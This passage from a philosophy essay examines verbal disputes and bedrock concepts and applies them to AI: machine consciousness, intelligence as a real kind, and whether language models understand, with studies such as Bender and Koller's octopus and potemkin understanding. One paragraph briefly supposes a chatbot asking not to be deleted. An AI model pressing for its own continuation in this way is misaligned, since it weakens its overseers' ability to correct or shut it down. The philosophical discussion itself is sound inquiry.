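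The third example comes from metaphysics. Mereological nihilists hold that nothing has parts, so there are particles arranged in the shape of a table but no tables. Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, shows that an odd use of "table" can't fully explain their disagreement with people who believe in tables. In a world with exactly two particles, someone who believes that any two things make up a third will say that at least three things exist, and a nihilist will say that only two do. Neither of them has mentioned tables, so if the dispute is verbal, it must be over the word "exist". They could replace it with exist₁, which covers only things without parts, and exist₂, which also covers whatever those things make up. They would then agree that only particles exist₁ and that tables exist₂, but they would insist that they still disagree about what exists.

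Chalmers's argument from these cases has three premises:

1. When people bar one of these words and its near-synonyms, they can find no disagreement in other words that explains the original one.
2. At least some disputes that use the word are substantive all the same.
3. If a dispute is substantive and no disagreement in more basic words explains it, then it turns on a bedrock concept. (This is a definition.)

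It follows that there are bedrock concepts. When a dispute is about one of them, the failure to restate it without the disputed word doesn't show that the dispute is merely verbal.

"Explains" has a strict sense here. Two people may disagree about whether mice are conscious because they disagree about how mice behave. For anyone who thinks consciousness is something over and above behavior, the behavior is only evidence, and the dispute isn't about the behavior itself. The two-way test from the previous section can't capture this distinction. It can link a dispute over whether mice are conscious to one over whether they can see, but it doesn't show which is more basic.

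The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Chalmers supports mainly by appeal to intuition. He is right that nothing in the procedure shows moral disputes to be empty, but that doesn't show they are substantive either. People can feel that they disagree when their dispute is merely verbal, as James's companions did about the squirrel.

### Why "car" does not qualify

People could always avoid admitting that a dispute is verbal if they could call any word bedrock, but Chalmers thinks that claim is rarely plausible. Two people who agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine, history and use, but not about whether it is a car, are disagreeing about the word "car". He says the same of "physicalism". Some philosophers use it for the thesis that everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would describe. Others add that those properties must not be mental. If two physicalists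 agree about which of these theses is true and which is more important, it is hard to see what else they could be arguing about.

He offers several kinds of evidence that a concept is bedrock, none of them conclusive:

- People can coherently imagine all the other facts staying the same while the disputed one changes. Many philosophers say they can conceive of a being that behaves and processes information exactly as a human does but has no experience.
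- The question stays open under every description in other terms. However fully someone describes an act without moral words, it makes sense to ask whether it was right.
- The concept keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts but resists analysis itself.
- Repeated attempts to find a more basic disagreement have failed, though the right words may simply not have occurred to anyone yet.

Besides moral and conscious concepts, his tentative list includes negation, some kind of necessity, order in time, "I" and "now".

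A bedrock concept need not refer to anything basic in the world. Someone could believe that consciousness is just brain activity and still hold that a dispute about it cannot be restated in other words. Conversely, an electron's charge may be among the most basic features of the universe, but physicists can restate a dispute about charge by describing what charged particles do.

### Holists and deflationists

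Holists deny that any concept is more basic than all the rest. They think words form a web, so people can clarify "conscious" by talking about seeing just as well as the other way round. Chalmers replies that talking about consciousness to clarify seeing seems more helpful than the reverse. Asking whether a mouse's seeing involves conscious experience clarifies a dispute about whether it sees, but asking whether it sees does little to clarify a dispute about whether it is conscious. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against holism, but thinks a holist can accept something close to his view, on which a family of words is bedrock although no single member is. People would then need some moral word to state a moral dispute, but no particular one.

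If a more radical kind of holism, associated with Quine, is right, there may be no way to separate a change in what a word means from a change in what people believe. In later work, Chalmers tried to draw that line using degrees of confidence. Roughly, a sentence has changed its meaning for a rational person if their confidence in it after learning new evidence differs from the confidence they previously had in it, supposing that evidence. Heck gives a counterexample in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*. Suppose you discovered that most people, and the dictionaries, apply "bachelor" to any man who isn't in a sexually exclusive relationship. You would stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried", and you could have predicted this. By Chalmers's test the meaning has stayed the same, though it looks as if you have changed what you mean by "bachelor". This shows that Chalmers's test fails,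 but there may still be a line between changes of meaning and changes of belief.

Deflationists agree that the two sides can't restate their disagreement without the word "conscious", and conclude that no substantive question remains. In *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett argued that any further question about consciousness is empty once we settle the functional facts, meaning what a creature can tell apart, what it can report and whether it has thoughts about its own thoughts. Chalmers disagrees, but he concedes that the case of "conscious" has the same structure as the case of "physicalism". A deflationist can fairly ask why the lack of other words should show that the dispute over "physicalism" is verbal but the dispute over "conscious" is deep.

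Those who believe in a further question often cite Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, argues that physicalists can treat this as a case of a familiar puzzle about names. A person who knows that Hesperus is visible in the evening seems to learn something when told that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. Mary may likewise have encountered a fact she already knew, presented in a new way. If so, her story is weak evidence that the physical facts leave anything out. But "conscious" could still be bedrock, because there may be no other words that present the fact in that way.

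The argument over "exist" has reached a similar standoff. Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, treats disputes about which visible physical objects exist as verbal. Sider points out that in an ordinary verbal dispute, such as one over whether geese live by the bank, both people will accept "riverbank" and "financial bank" as translations, but a believer in tables won't accept "there are particles arranged in the shape of a table" as a translation of "there are tables". Sider adds that this doesn't refute the deflationists, who never said that people in a verbal dispute could themselves tell that they were talking past each other.

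As Kocurek observes, both camps appeal to charity. One believes metaphysicians when they say that they all mean the same thing by "exist". The other believes what each of them says about tables, and concludes that they mean different things. Either way, some metaphysicians are mistaken, whether about tables or about sharing a meaning. Kocurek suspects that whether this dispute is verbal is itself a matter of interpretation.

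### Could a chatbot be conscious?

Suppose Hana says a chatbot is conscious and Victor says it isn't. They agree not to use "conscious", or "experience", "sentient", "feel" and "something it is like", which would bring back the same dispute. They may then find that they disagree about how the chatbot works. Hana thinks its reports about its own states depend on what is happening inside the network. Victor thinks it would produce the same reports whatever was happening there. Researchers could test this by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the reports change.

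Whether they were arguing about this depends on what they meant by "conscious". If both call a system conscious when it can monitor and report its own states, the experiment bears directly on their dispute. Once they agree about every such ability, any remaining disagreement is verbal, and both Chalmers and Dennett would accept this. But if they mean that there is something it is like to be the chatbot, the accuracy of its reports is at most evidence. Even if they agreed about all its abilities and inner workings, Hana could still say that it has experiences and Victor could deny it. Chalmers would say that a substantive question remained, which no further fact about the chatbot's functioning would answer, while Dennett would say that no question remained.

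People's verdicts about what is conscious aren't enough to tell us whether their dispute is merely verbal. Chalmers imagines one community that says only humans are conscious and another that says flies are. A charitable interpreter would normally conclude that the communities use the word differently, perhaps for self-reflection in one and mere perception in the other. But with a bedrock concept, people can mean the same thing and reach very different conclusions. So if one researcher thinks no machine could ever be conscious and another thinks simple ones already are, it would be hasty to assume they are talking about different things.

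Deflationism also settles less than it may seem to. If Hana and Victor both accepted Dennett's view, they would still have to decide whether it would be wrong to delete a chatbot that asked them not to. Since they couldn't wait for someone to discover whether it really had experiences, they would have to decide which of its abilities mattered morally, and they might disagree about that even if they agreed about consciousness.

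### Whether an AI future would be good

Hana and Victor disagree about a future in which AI systems run the economy and the government. People in this future are healthy and say they are content, but they no longer make any important decisions. Hana thinks this future would be good, and Victor thinks it would be bad. If they are barred from using the word "good", they may find that they disagree about facts, such as whether people would stay content for long or could take back control if they wanted to. If they settle all of these questions and still disagree, they will need words like "worthwhile" or "ought" to state their remaining disagreement.

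Chalmers describes several views of what would then remain. If "ought" or "good" is bedrock, Hana and Victor have a real disagreement that they can't put in more basic words. Some moral subjectivists would call it verbal, because Hana and Victor are each talking about what certain people prefer, but have different people in mind. Expressivists think moral words don't describe anything, but would still likely call the disagreement real. Others think disputes about what is good are really about specific virtues and vices. On that view, Hana and Victor could make progress by asking whether the people in this future would be servile.

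In practice, people who argue about the future of AI are unlikely to agree on all the other facts. Calling the dispute "just about values" early on may hide a disagreement about whether people could take back control, which evidence could help settle.

### Real kinds

The objection from real kinds applies to many more words than the argument about bedrock. It starts from semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew what either liquid was made of, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". They are talking about different substances, even though nothing inside them differs. Two people on Earth in 1750 could have agreed about everything else they knew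 how to say about a sample from Twin Earth and still disagreed about whether it was water, and one of them would have been right.

Chemists can restate the dispute without the word "water" by asking whether the sample is H₂O, so this isn't yet a counterexample to the method. The stronger claim is that there can be a fact about what something is even after people have agreed about everything else, including the chemistry. Sider's work offers a way to defend this claim. He thinks some ways of grouping things match real divisions in the world and others don't. In an example from Nelson Goodman, a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not first observed before then. People could describe the world in terms of grue without saying anything false, but Sider thinks they would fail to understand the world. He also takes up David Lewis's idea that real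 divisions act as "reference magnets". On this view, other things being equal, a word refers to a grouping that matches a real division, even if speakers' use of the word also fits another grouping.

This idea also underlies the test of substance that Knoll adapts, under which a question has substance if its answer stays the same on every equally good meaning. In *Substantivity in Feminist Metaphysics*, Sider (2017) counts only the meanings that match real divisions and fit the word's role in people's thinking equally well. "Pluto is a planet" lacks substance because astronomers could have chosen either of two good meanings for "planet", but "At least one planet orbits the sun" has substance because Jupiter is a planet on all the good meanings. A grouping matches a real division if it plays a part in a theory that explains causes and effects, so groupings in biology or economics may qualify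 as well as those in physics.

Sider's most persuasive case is the shape of space. Hans Reichenbach held that physicists could describe space as curved, or as flat with universal forces that distort every measuring rod. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, and he thought the choice between them was a convention. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, replies that only one of them uses the distance relations that space really has. If he is right, people who agree about every measurement can still disagree about a fact. But this dispute may also be bedrock, since Chalmers's list includes concepts of location and the dispute would be hard to state without any words for distance, shape or force.

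Sassarini gives the more ordinary example of polar bears, which may have split from brown bears about half a million years ago but can still interbreed with them and have fertile offspring. Whether the two belong to the same species seems to depend on whether ancestry or interbreeding matters more. She argues that one of these criteria may give an objectively more explanatory classification, and that consulting a dictionary could not settle which. If so, people who agree on all the facts about individual bears could still disagree about what a species is.

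Biologists can state this disagreement without the word "species" by asking which classification explains more. Chalmers and Sassarini would disagree about how the answer applies to polar bears. Chalmers could say that it is relevant to them only because it shows how biologists should use "species". The question would then be like that of how astronomers should use "planet", and by his rule it wouldn't be part of the original dispute. Sassarini would say that the answer shows what species are, and that the best use of the word follows from that. She accepts that there may be no objective answer if two classifications are equally good.

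### Is intelligence a real kind?

Suppose researchers discovered a single capacity that explains why a person or machine that does well at one mental task tends to do well at others, including new ones. By Sider's standard it would be a real kind, even if it came from neurons in people and computer chips in machines. Two engineers could agree about every test score a system had ever achieved and disagree about whether this capacity or a vast store of memorized answers produced those scores. Their disagreement would be about much more than how to use a word, because the two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar tasks.

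But the engineers can state their disagreement without the word "intelligent", so the method of elimination would reveal it. The method wouldn't reveal a disagreement about whether having this capacity is what makes something intelligent. Whether it is depends partly on what sort of word "intelligent" is. "Water" refers to a particular substance, even if something else looks like it, while "waterproof" applies to anything that keeps water out, whatever it is made of. If "intelligent" is like "water", a system with the right scores but the wrong capacity isn't intelligent. If it is like "waterproof", the scores may be enough. So even if general intelligence is one real capacity, "Is this system intelligent?" may still be partly a question about usage.

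There may also be no single capacity that the word names. The language models in the previous section that could write a program for a long calculation often couldn't do the calculation themselves, so a system can have one of these abilities without the other. If the word fits several capacities equally well, Sider's test gives a mixed result. The question has substance for a system that has all of them or none. For a system that learns new tasks quickly but can't follow a long plan, it may have no more substance than the question about Pluto.

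### Asking what plays the role

Chalmers's general reply is to ask what plays the roles that people want X to play, rather than what X really is. For intelligence, one role might be to predict how a system will do on tasks it has never seen, and another to explain why it can pursue a goal despite obstacles. Researchers can find out which capacities play which roles. Once they know, he thinks, it matters little which capacity is called "intelligence". He expects most terms to turn out like "gene", where biologists have found several things that deserve the name and play different roles.

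Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson have objected that a question such as "Is intelligence this capacity or that one?" is about the world rather than words, and is as worth getting right as any other question about the world. Chalmers answers that someone who already knows everything about both capacities, and about how people use the word, would gain no real understanding from also learning which one is intelligence. He says valuing that extra true belief for its own sake would be "fetishistic".

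This is a good answer when different capacities play different roles. It is less convincing when a single property plays all of them best, which Chalmers allows but thinks is rare. If one capacity predicted performance on new tasks, explained success in pursuing goals and did everything else people had wanted from intelligence, it would be natural to say that researchers had discovered what intelligence is. Chalmers could still say that the important discovery was about the roles. But there would no longer be several notions of intelligence to choose from, so it would matter little whether we called the remaining question one of usage.

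Sassarini accuses Chalmers of treating the choice between candidates as merely pragmatic, when it may depend on which gives the better theory. The charge is only partly fair, because Chalmers agrees that whether a capacity can play a given role is a matter of fact. His reply is weakest on the word "explain". Suppose one researcher says that a single broad capacity explains a system's success, and another says that thousands of narrow skills explain it. If they expect different results when the system is given a new task, they can drop "explain" and run the test. If they make the same predictions about every task and every change to the system but still disagree about which account explains its success, Chalmers would have to call the dispute verbal or admit that explanation is a bedrock concept. He lists explanation as "just possibly" bedrock, and remarks that many philosophical disputes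 turn into disputes over what explains what.

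## Do language models understand?

The dispute over whether language models understand text is older and broader than the one over puzzles and "reasoning". Part of it is about what the models can do and how they work, which researchers can test. Another part may be about consciousness, where barring the use of certain words can hide a real disagreement. The rest is about what the word "understand" means, and the two sides' statements give a first idea of how large that part is.

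### Form, meaning and the octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), gives the best-known argument that language models do not understand. The argument covers any system that learns only by predicting text. Such a system has access only to what they call form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, made up of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent is about an actual window. They argue that a system that has encountered only expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

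Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing, and A takes it for a real answer. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave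 it a similar plea.

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) defends one of the strongest versions of the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Cappelen and Dever begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that a system that understands and answers questions must have the other mental states that go with doing so. They think sceptics often rely on bad arguments. Some sceptics infer that language models just predict text from the fact that they predict text, which is like inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player from the fact that he is a basketball player. Others treat odd mistakes as evidence that there is no mind at work, though children often say bizarre things too.

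*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, in which people who work on natural language processing split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. Even at the time, it couldn't show how many respondents disagreed about the models and how many disagreed only about what "understand" means.

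### Chatbot Z

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) think the two camps define understanding differently, and that the difference is over consciousness. They ask whether a hypothetical chatbot called Z understands. Anyone can inspect Z's code, its training data and everything else about it. It only performs mathematical operations, and it excels on every language test that anyone has devised or ever will. As far as anyone can tell, it has no experiences.

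People who say yes are using something like the first of these definitions, and people who say no are using something like the second:

- **Functional understanding:** a system functionally understands a task if it does the task at least as well as a human expert.
- **Conscious understanding:** a system consciously understands a task if it functionally understands the task and there is also something it is like to be that system.

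This is the subscript gambit. Both camps can agree that Z has understanding₁ but lacks understanding₂. If no other disagreement remained, the dispute would be wholly verbal.

One objection is that whether Z understands depends on how it works. Perhaps Z understands if it reasons its way to its answers, but not if it looks them up in an enormous table. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z couldn't be using a table. People can produce infinitely many texts and a computer can store only finitely many answers, so a table would fail somewhere, but Z never fails. The same goes for shallow correlations, which by definition break down in some cases. This reply depends on the stipulation that Z passes every possible test. A real model has passed only some tests, so how it works is still evidence of how it will do on the others.

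### Did the sceptics mean consciousness?

The diagnosis fits some sceptics well. In John Searle's Chinese Room story, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote Searle saying in 2010 that the story showed that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". They also quote the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it had felt.

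Reading "understanding" as conscious understanding fits Bender and Koller badly. Goldstein and Stanovsky support this reading with a passage that Bender wrote with other colleagues in 2021, which says that people in conversation are aware of what they share and keep track of each other's mental states. That passage is about intentions and common knowledge, not necessarily experience. In the original argument, the octopus gets lonely, so it is presumably conscious, and it does as well as B at small talk. It therefore meets both conditions for conscious understanding of that task, yet Bender and Koller deny that it understands even its own replies, because it lacks a connection between the word "coconut" and coconuts.

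Another of their examples involves no conscious beings. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs. They take a program's meaning to be how it turns inputs into outputs, and they hold that the model couldn't learn this from the code alone. Pairing the programs with their inputs and outputs would supply what was missing, and nobody supposes that this would give the model conscious experience.

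Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. So they can say that nobody could build Z from text alone, without having to say that Z passes every test but still doesn't understand. People who agreed on every definition could still disagree about whether Z can be built that way, so the original dispute is at most partly verbal. Cappelen and Dever could even accept that understanding means getting from an expression to an intent, and add that ChatGPT does this whenever it tells someone the capital of France.

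Bender and Koller knew that wording was part of the problem. They criticized researchers for writing that their models "comprehend" text, and said that anyone using such words as technical terms should define them.

*Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leaves consciousness out and separates four other things that people may mean:

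1. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode a representation of the particular thing in question.
2. The weights encode a much more general ability to reason, which can model this thing and many unrelated ones.
3. The model has that general ability and also some distinction between its picture of the world and the world.
4. The model has that general ability and can also work through a problem slowly and explicitly, as people do when a quick answer isn't good enough.

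The author thought models obviously met the description in item 1, wouldn't have bet against item 2, and thought items 3 and 4 hadn't happened yet. Reasoning models now do something much like item 4.

The post's title goes further than its list supports. If one person requires slow, explicit reasoning for understanding and another accepts a simple representation, their dispute is wholly verbal only if they agree about which of the two a model has. The four items on the list are different claims about models, and the author says that experiments could in principle settle the arguments once people are clear about what they mean. The author also acknowledges guessing at what other people mean, and the list omits the connection to the world that Bender and Koller had in mind.

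### What is left without the word

Suppose both sides give up "understand", "comprehend", "know", "grasp" and other near-synonyms. It is sensible to give up "believe" and "think" as well. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that such words make it easier to see language models as more human than they are. Both sides can still state at least four questions, which correspond closely to the accounts of understanding in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science.

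| Question | Matching account of understanding | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain structures that track the subject matter? | Model-based | Reading and altering its internal activity |
| Does its success carry over to unfamiliar cases? | Ability-based | New or altered tasks |
| Do its words refer to things it has never perceived or acted on? | Etiology-based (about causal history) | Its training and its contact with the world |
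| Does it have experiences? | Phenomenology-based | No agreed measure |

Chen and colleagues treat the model-based and ability-based accounts as the two main options. The other two are extra requirements that someone might add to either.

They use two simple systems to show how people who agree on the facts can end up in a dispute. Both systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76 percent. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scores higher. Dr Decode says that EQUATION does, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. If the two stop using "understanding", they can ask which system would do better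 on a time that isn't in the table. Both would say EQUATION, so they disagree only about the word.

People often dispute the facts about real models, and they may also have different systems in mind. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model, the same model with tools or outside information, and a model and its user considered as a unit. Someone who says that "the AI" can't do arithmetic may mean the model alone, while someone who disagrees may mean a model with a calculator.

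### Structures inside the model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks carry out their computations. In its clearest example, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared in several languages, and also for indirect descriptions and photographs of the bridge. It reached full strength only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general pattern for bridges or famous landmarks.

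The researchers then forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answered that it had none, but after this change it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The intervention showed that the pattern helped to produce the model's answers. Correlation alone could not show this, because any system that predicts text well is bound to contain something that correlates with the text's subject, and a critic could accept the correlation but deny that the model used it.

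Beckmann and Queloz call a pattern like this a feature, and think it serves some of the functions that a concept serves for a person. They describe two further levels of organization. A model can connect features, such as Michael Jordan and basketball, and update those connections as the situation described in a text changes. It can also replace many memorized facts with one compact mechanism that generates them. Evidence for such replacement comes from grokking, in which a model seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then abruptly begins to get new examples right. Its internal workings usually become simpler during this change.

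These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models contain only statistics about which words follow which. But Beckmann and Queloz also report that models memorize passages word for word and use shallow rules of thumb, often alongside the more sophisticated mechanisms.

Good performance does not show that a model has a coherent picture of its subject. Researchers trained one model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the state of the board from its internal activity. A model trained on routes through Manhattan had a much less coherent picture of the city, as Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers who studied it, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). The model gave accurate directions 99 percent of the time, but when the researchers built a map from its answers, they found invented roads, leaps across Central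 Park and diagonal streets across the grid.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how complete and consistent the structures are, and how much of a model's success they account for. Settling it would not change everyone's verdict. Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability can't discover a model's mental states, and they base their case on ChatGPT's observable behavior. If every feature that Beckmann and Queloz describe turned out to be an artifact, Cappelen and Dever would presumably still say that ChatGPT understands questions. By the two-way test, the question about structures is therefore not part of their dispute, though it is part of some other people's.

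### Unfamiliar cases

Exam designers assume that people go wrong in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks haiku lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this assumption into a definition. It represents a way of interpreting a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid or not, and writes f* for the correct one. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions such that any human whose f agrees with f* on all of them must have f = f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the whole keystone right but its f differs from f* somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages of Russian legend. The definition doesn't use the word "understanding".

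Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were right. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. The models failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and just as often when asked to edit one. They misjudged whether something was an example about 27 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The paper reports this rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

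Newer models have overtaken all seven of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The warning about exams still applies. A high score on a test designed for people guarantees the same ability in a model only if the model's possible mistakes are like people's, and there is no reason to assume they are. The argument's weaker part is its premise that no person could define a concept and then fail to apply it. Many people can explain the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Cappelen and Dever would add that such failures show what a mind is bad at, not that there is no mind. They would accept all the measurements and dispute only what to call the result.

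A similar debate took place over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the experiments. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model should answer that this person will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass tests of this kind. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model didn't account for the fact that the person could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that the models probably had no theory of mind. Researchers who later analyzed the mistakes found that many occurred because the models hadn't worked out that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the prompt stated this explicitly. The models could represent what someone believed but lacked some basic knowledge about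 bags, which isn't surprising because they had never seen one.

There is also strong evidence that language models' success carries over to new problems. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and later models have gone further. The problems are new each year, so a model can't reach that standard by remembering last year's answers. But models tend to fail in unexpected places, as they did with the Tower of Hanoi, and a model that does well on a hard problem may do badly on an easy variation of another.

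People can still disagree about where the next failure will be. If someone says that a model doesn't understand chemistry, it is useful to ask which altered chemistry problems it will get wrong. An answer gives the two sides a prediction to test. If the critic expects the model to solve every such problem, the objection must rest on something other than performance.

### Words and things

Bender and Koller said that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, because it had only ever come across the word. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice on fending off a bear with two sticks, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the internet contains a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the islanders had never discussed the subject. The argument is, however, limited to systems trained only on text. Many of the most capable models now also process images, and developers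 train them further on people's reactions to their answers. Even if the argument holds for GPT-2, it doesn't show that these newer models have no connection to the world.

There is evidence that even models trained only on text can get more information about things from words than the story suggests. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He suspects that people who say models have no semantics largely agree with people who grant them the inferential kind, and that the two groups differ over what to count as syntax.

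Søgaard's argument for reference starts from how a model arranges words internally, with related words close together. The arrangements that models learn for different languages are so similar in shape that researchers can line them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without giving the computer any translations. They also resemble the arrangements that vision systems learn from pictures. Suppose the octopus had learned a large vocabulary that included "coconut", "rope" and "mango", and had arranged the words in a way that matched how the things look. If it later came ashore, it might be able to work out which was which without anyone pointing. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it matches words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself.

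Other philosophers think the history of the word "strawberry" is enough for a language model's use of it to refer to strawberries. On a widely held view, people today can refer to Napoleon because their use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to Napoleon himself. Language models learn from text by people who belong to such chains, and many of those people have eaten strawberries. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues instead that the outputs have no meaning because models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and that deferring to human speakers doesn't make up for this.

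Both sides accept that the chain exists. If they stop using "refer" and "mean", they can still ask whether a model can match the word to a photograph, whether it would correct its claims about strawberries if shown a new variety, and whether anything inside it counts as an intention. If they agreed on all of this and still disagreed about whether the word refers, it would be hard to say what they were disagreeing about. This part of the dispute looks largely verbal, unless reference is a bedrock concept.

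The dispute over whether language models understand quickly turns into one about theories of reference, as Søgaard's argument against one intermediate view shows. Some philosophers hold that only models trained on human feedback can refer. Søgaard objects that feedback might happen to leave a model unchanged. There could then be two identical models, of which only the one trained on feedback refers. He finds that absurd. But the man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are also identical, and people who accept Putnam's story already think they refer to different liquids.

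*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) traces the idea that thinking depends on the senses to Aristotle and Aquinas. The example of the transparent bag suggests that perception helps. Researchers can test the claim that models that have seen things make fewer mistakes about them, but it is weaker than the claim that a system without senses can't mean anything.

### Experience

There is little evidence on whether models have experiences. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of experience in general, or way to measure it. If "conscious" is a bedrock concept, people could agree about everything a model does and still have a real disagreement about whether it is conscious.

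How much this matters to the debate depends on what the model is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues quote a philosopher's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she doesn't know the word. Someone who says that a therapy chatbot can't understand grief may similarly mean that it has never grieved, and for that person Goldstein and Stanovsky's diagnosis is right. Someone who says that a chatbot doesn't understand Java is much less likely to mean that it lacks feelings.

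People can also answer the two questions differently. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on arguments against machine minds, suggests there may be a better case for crediting language models with knowledge and beliefs than with conscious experience. Someone who accepts this will say that models understand some things but leave open whether they feel anything.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers has applied a version of his own method to these systems. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behavior as that of a system that believes it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Philosophers called interpretivists hold that being interpretable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs. Chalmers uses their definition for his new term but doesn't claim that it captures what belief is.

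The term "quasi-believes" works well for many practical purposes. Suppose a coding assistant keeps calling functions that exist only on Linux, although the user has a Mac. One engineer says the assistant believes it is working on Linux, and another replies that language models don't believe anything. They can agree that it quasi-believes it is on Linux and correct the instructions. This settles their dispute because they disagreed only over the word "believes."

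Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term "quasi-belief" avoids the interesting question. Chalmers says that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, may have quasi-desired to hear more about its users. Congdon thinks that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, and that people will eventually have to decide whether the modern one has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He adds that a user can reverse many of a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by saying that a consistent core is enough, and that a system may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it behaves inconsistently.

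The satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) shows how such a substitution can fail. A speaker wants to discuss the beliefs of language models, but someone objects to the word "beliefs", so the speaker offers "probability distribution" instead. Someone objects to that too. The speaker tries "belief-like representation", which nobody can make sense of, and then "risk representations", but an audience member objects that models don't feel things. The dispute continues with each new phrase because the speaker never settles what using it commits anyone to. "Quasi-belief" is less prone to this problem because it comes with a definition. But people may still take it to mean "not really a belief", which would answer the question the term was meant to set aside.

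Chalmers may have resolved the larger dispute or only postponed it, depending on what his critics think a quasi-belief lacks. Congdon can contrast ELIZA with a modern model without using the word "belief", because the two differ enormously in internal structure and in the range of problems they can handle. Someone who thinks belief involves a link to the outside world can ask about a model's training and its access to images and tools. The same questions remained when "understand" was barred, and evidence can help answer most of them. For someone who thinks belief requires experience, the prefix "quasi-" only postpones the dispute. If a critic agrees with Chalmers on all these questions but still insists that models have only quasi-beliefs, the critic has to say what else a belief would add.

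## Is AI a normal technology?

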